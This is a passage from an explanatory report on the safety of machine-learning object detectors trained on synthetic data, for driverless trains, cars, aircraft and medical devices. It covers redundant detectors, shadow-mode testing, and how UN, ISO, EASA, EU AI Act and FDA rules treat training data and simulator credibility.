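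SMIRK's design made such mistakes more dangerous because once the monitor rejected an object, the system ignored it in all later images. One false alarm could therefore prevent the car from braking for a person. On a train, an alarm should lead to a cautious response such as slowing down. False alarms would then cause delays instead of missed people, but if there were too many, operators might be tempted to raise the threshold.

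### Redundant detectors

A second detector can compensate for some of the first one's errors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses this approach for driverless freight trains, with redundant channels whose failures are statistically independent. If each of two such channels misses 5% of obstacles, both miss the same obstacle in 0.25% of cases, which is below the 1% limit for the regional train.

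Training both channels on data from the same simulator can undermine this independence. Suppose 1% of real obstacles are of a kind the simulator never produces, and both channels always miss them. Each channel still misses 5% of obstacles overall, but both now miss the same obstacle in about 1.16% of cases, which exceeds the limit. Using two networks with different architectures would not fix this if the same obstacles are missing from their training data. A lidar channel that measures an obstacle's shape without a trained network would be a more convincing second channel, though heavy snow could still affect both sensors.

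### Evidence from recent railway projects

The train project used much of this approach but did not complete the argument. According to its final report, a full proof of safety was never the aim, and the evidence was to come from a virtual test field because test runs on a working railway are difficult and expensive. Simulated tests can show how the safety case would work, but not that the gap between simulation and reality is harmless.

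The project implemented 20 metrics for performance, robustness, explainability and data quality. They include measures for recognising unfamiliar inputs and checking how well the data covers the ODD, but none of the names in the list refers to comparing real and synthetic data. Fraunhofer IKS also developed PROWL, a method for detecting objects outside the ODD without labelled examples. Experts from the TÜV organisations, which carry out technical inspections in Germany, assessed the safety concept.

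In 2025, Zeller and Schnitzer listed four concerns that the project could not show to be under control: synthetic data, unreliable behaviour in rare cases, uncertainty in the model's predictions, and changes in the data over time. The last three require reliable monitoring in service. Methods for detecting changes in the data exist, but the project had not yet applied them to the train. A safety case that relies on monitors to cover the reality gap would therefore depend on another unsolved problem, at least for now.

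More real evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the system runs on a train in normal service but does not control it. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2026), a programme to digitalise Germany's railways, reports that a Bosch object detection system has run this way on a Stuttgart commuter train. Developers can use the real images from these journeys to measure false alarms, calibrate monitors and compare the system's activations on real and synthetic images.

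Shadow mode is much less useful for measuring missed obstacles. By the $3/n$ rule, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. If each train meets fewer than one dangerous obstacle a year, a fleet of 60 trains would need more than five years to collect that many encounters. Most of the evidence about missed obstacles therefore has to come from staged tests and simulation.

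## What regulators and standards require

Regulators increasingly accept safety cases, but they leave developers to decide how closely synthetic training data must match reality. As of late 2026, none of the main rules and standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices sets a numerical limit on the reality gap. The driving rules focus on the simulators manufacturers use for testing. Under aviation guidance and the EU's AI Act, training data should be complete and representative, but neither specifies how to measure these qualities.

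### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of two documents with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the US, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three countries abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules.

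Neither document binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. For the technical regulation, the US road safety agency NHTSA explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that governments start their own process to adopt all or part of it, and notify the forum in writing if they cannot. China has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

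Both UN documents require a manufacturer to run a safety management system; test in simulation, on a track and on real roads; submit a safety case; and monitor its vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

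Training data is not among the six subjects in NHTSA's summary of the draft, but a manufacturer may still have to discuss it in the safety case, for example if the assessor asks why a detector should work in fog. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an additional management system for AI that would cover the whole life cycle of the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The proposal's title refers to a gap between AI and current norms, so the Dutch government considers the existing duties incomplete.

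### How the driving rules assess a simulator

The new rules are much more specific about virtual testing. They require manufacturers to describe their simulation tools and document the tools' scope, limitations and assumptions, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a blog post by rFpro, which sells simulators. This approach builds on earlier rules. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance systems (EUR-Lex) has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex), which already binds manufacturers, includes criteria for judging virtual results. The assessment in these earlier rules has four main parts.

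1. Management: the manufacturer records who built and ran the tools, which versions they used, and where the input data came from.
2. Description: it states what the simulation is for, what it assumes, where it stops being valid, and what makes its results uncertain.
3. Verification: it checks that the software calculates correctly, for example by using shorter time steps and confirming that the results barely change.
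4. Validation: it compares simulated results with physical tests, using measures and accuracy thresholds that suit the purpose.

Suppose a manufacturer stages 40 emergency stops in front of a dummy and simulates the same 40 stops. It decides in advance that the real and simulated distances left between the car and the dummy should agree to within half a metre. If they do, it can argue that the simulator is credible for stops at similar speeds on similar roads. The manufacturer sets this tolerance itself and has to defend it to the authority.

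A simulator can pass this assessment and still produce poor training data. If the manufacturer also uses it to render training images, the braking tests give no evidence about how many of those images should contain fog, whether the labels follow the right rules, or which roadside objects are missing. The tests may not even involve images, because many simulations skip the camera and give the driving software the exact positions of nearby objects. The *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* from Euro NCAP, a programme that rates the safety of new cars, allows a simulation to assume perfect perception, although properties such as the vehicle's mass and width must be representative. The protocol isn't law, and the assumption is reasonable for a test of braking or steering, but such a test cannot reveal a gap in perception.

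Authorities also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed explanation of Regulation 185 would let them run these tests in simulation if they stay within the tool's scope and capability. This would let them test dangerous scenarios cheaply. But if an authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, its tests will share that simulator's errors and can give the same false confidence.

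The rules affect training data indirectly when a developer changes it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN draft on AI in vehicles treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again. A manufacturer that added 10,000 rendered images of cyclists and retrained its model would therefore need new evidence, even though no UN limit applies to the images themselves.

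### ISO standards for AI in vehicles

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address training data more directly. Both are voluntary, though a manufacturer can cite them in a safety case.

ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by an inadequate design rather than a fault, such as when a working detector misses a person in low sun. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the hazardous groups. Simulation helps mainly with the known hazardous scenarios.

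ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It treats a data set much like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A developer using synthetic images would have to determine what the data must contain for the system to be safe, then check that it does. The standard covers training as well as testing, so it addresses much of what the UN rules leave open. But the developer still chooses how to measure the match between synthetic and real data, and how close it must be.

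### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses training data in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. One aim of the paper is to provide a framework for checking that training and verification data is complete and representative. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects.

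A complete data set covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and a representative one has roughly the same mix of conditions as real operation. In the transfer theorems' terms, completeness concerns support and representativeness concerns density ratios. Both definitions apply however a developer made the data, so rendered images of runways would have to meet the same standard as photographs.

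Synthetic data can easily appear complete without being realistic. Suppose a developer divides the ODD of a runway detector into five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and six types of runway, which gives 120 combinations. A simulator can render 1,000 images of each, which makes the data set complete by this count even if the simulated asphalt looks like plastic. Covering a list of conditions therefore addresses much of the content gap but none of the appearance gap.

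Representativeness raises a different problem, because developers often use synthetic data to change the mix of conditions. If low sun affects one landing in 1,000, a developer might raise its share of the training images to 10%, which could well make the detector safer. Strictly requiring realistic proportions makes more sense for test data, where they affect the estimated failure rate, than for training data.

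Completeness and representativeness are difficult to measure. *MLEAP*, a 2024 study for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, tested existing methods on data that included images of aircraft damage and tables for a drone's collision-avoidance system. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties, but no method could isolate even some of them. The methods tested on speech data gave no useful results. Galibert and colleagues still found the results encouraging overall. They recommend using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model to reveal what is missing. They conclude that no single tool is sufficient and that experts have to interpret the results.

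EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that offers technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. The exclusion applies to the AI on the aircraft, so it would not obviously rule out a conventional runway detector trained on generated images.

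### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to make training data match the target domain. For high-risk systems, it requires training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A developer who trains only on rendered images would therefore have to argue that those images are representative enough, but the Act sets no measure or threshold for this. In the version published in 2024, the article mentions synthetic data only in a privacy provision, which allows developers to use sensitive personal data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

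Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft. Under the Act, they remain subject to their own laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposal is part of that process for aviation. Article 10's requirements would likewise reach the driverless regional train only through future railway rules.

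As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 10 directly to medical devices whose AI needs an outside assessment, originally from 2 August 2027. The EU has since amended the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's draft of that law would have postponed the requirements for such products until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The law's entry into force is among the headlines published with ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

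### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers simulation and training data in separate guidance documents, neither of which is legally binding. Its 2023 guidance on computer modelling applies to physics-based simulations that a company submits as evidence, such as a calculation of the stress in an implant. The FDA expects the company to state the question the model is meant to answer, how much the decision depends on the model, and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The more the decision depends on the model and the greater the possible harm, the stronger the evidence supporting the model should be.

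The 2023 guidance was written for physics-based models and does not cover machine-learning models. A program like SyntheX, which calculates X-rays from CT scans, resembles the models it was written for, but a diffusion model that generates X-rays does not. Even for SyntheX, evidence of physical accuracy would not address the content gap.

Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers of AI devices describe their training and test data and explain how the data represents the device's intended patients. It sets no limit on how far simulated images may differ from real ones. Developers can instead rely mainly on tests with real patients' images that were not used in training. These tests provide direct evidence about the target domain, and hospitals can supply images of common conditions far more easily than a railway can supply images of people on the track.

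### Whether a developer must show a match

The table compares the rules by what they require of training data and of simulators for testing.

| Rule or standard | Training data | Test simulator | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | No separate heading in the summary of the parallel draft; may come up in the safety case | Credibility assessment | Not yet in force |
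| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Same | Same | Depends on national law |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer sets and checks data requirements | Developer justifies its test methods | Voluntary |
| EASA concept paper | Complete and representative | Not its main subject | Guidance |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Sufficiently representative | Applies to test data, not specifically to simulators | Law, with later application dates |
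| FDA guidance | Explain how it represents the patients | Credibility assessment for physics-based models | Not binding |

A developer who follows the documents on aviation, medicine or high-risk AI has to justify the training data, but can choose the measure. One team might count images for each condition in the operational design domain (ODD), another might compare activations, and a third might report scores on real images. These measures can disagree, so an assessor could accept a data set under one measure that would fail under another.

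### Why the rules avoid fixed limits

Carmakers argue that automated vehicles differ too much for one set of numerical requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the US, wants regulators to set safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It asks for requirements that depend on the risk and the operational design domain. For example, errors in detecting distant people may be acceptable in a slow campus shuttle but not in a lorry on a motorway. Associations of carmakers and suppliers told the UN forum that the safety-case approach ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation.

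Some regulators have practical reasons too. The Dutch proposal argues that rules for how a company manages its AI would avoid the need for a separate test procedure for each product and a new approval for each model update. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single, clear-cut performance limit. The weak link between data-set distances and real performance supports caution about numerical limits, since a legal maximum for FID could exclude useful training data and admit worse data.

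The Alliance is less happy with flexibility when it makes what is required unclear. It complains that the simulation requirements cover even the qualifications of individual staff but set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers cannot tell when they have tested enough. This matters especially in the US, where safety standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. A safety case works better where an authority reviews it before the vehicle goes on sale. The Alliance has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its objection is fair.

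The value of an individual argument also depends on how well it is assessed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN set up a working group on AI partly because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop it. The Alliance doubts that outside testers can assess these systems across the full range of complex road scenarios. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them.

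Regulators could keep the flexibility and still make the arguments easier to check by requiring a measure and threshold fixed in advance, and real-world results for each condition in the operational design domain (ODD). A careful assessor would ask for these anyway. Validation of test simulators already works in roughly this way, and regulators could extend the approach to training sets without setting a universal threshold.

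The UN groups have several chances to do so. They may adopt guidance on interpreting the driving rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and have until January 2029 to submit final drafts of the next amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Much remains open even for test simulators. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules listed uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points that still needed agreement.
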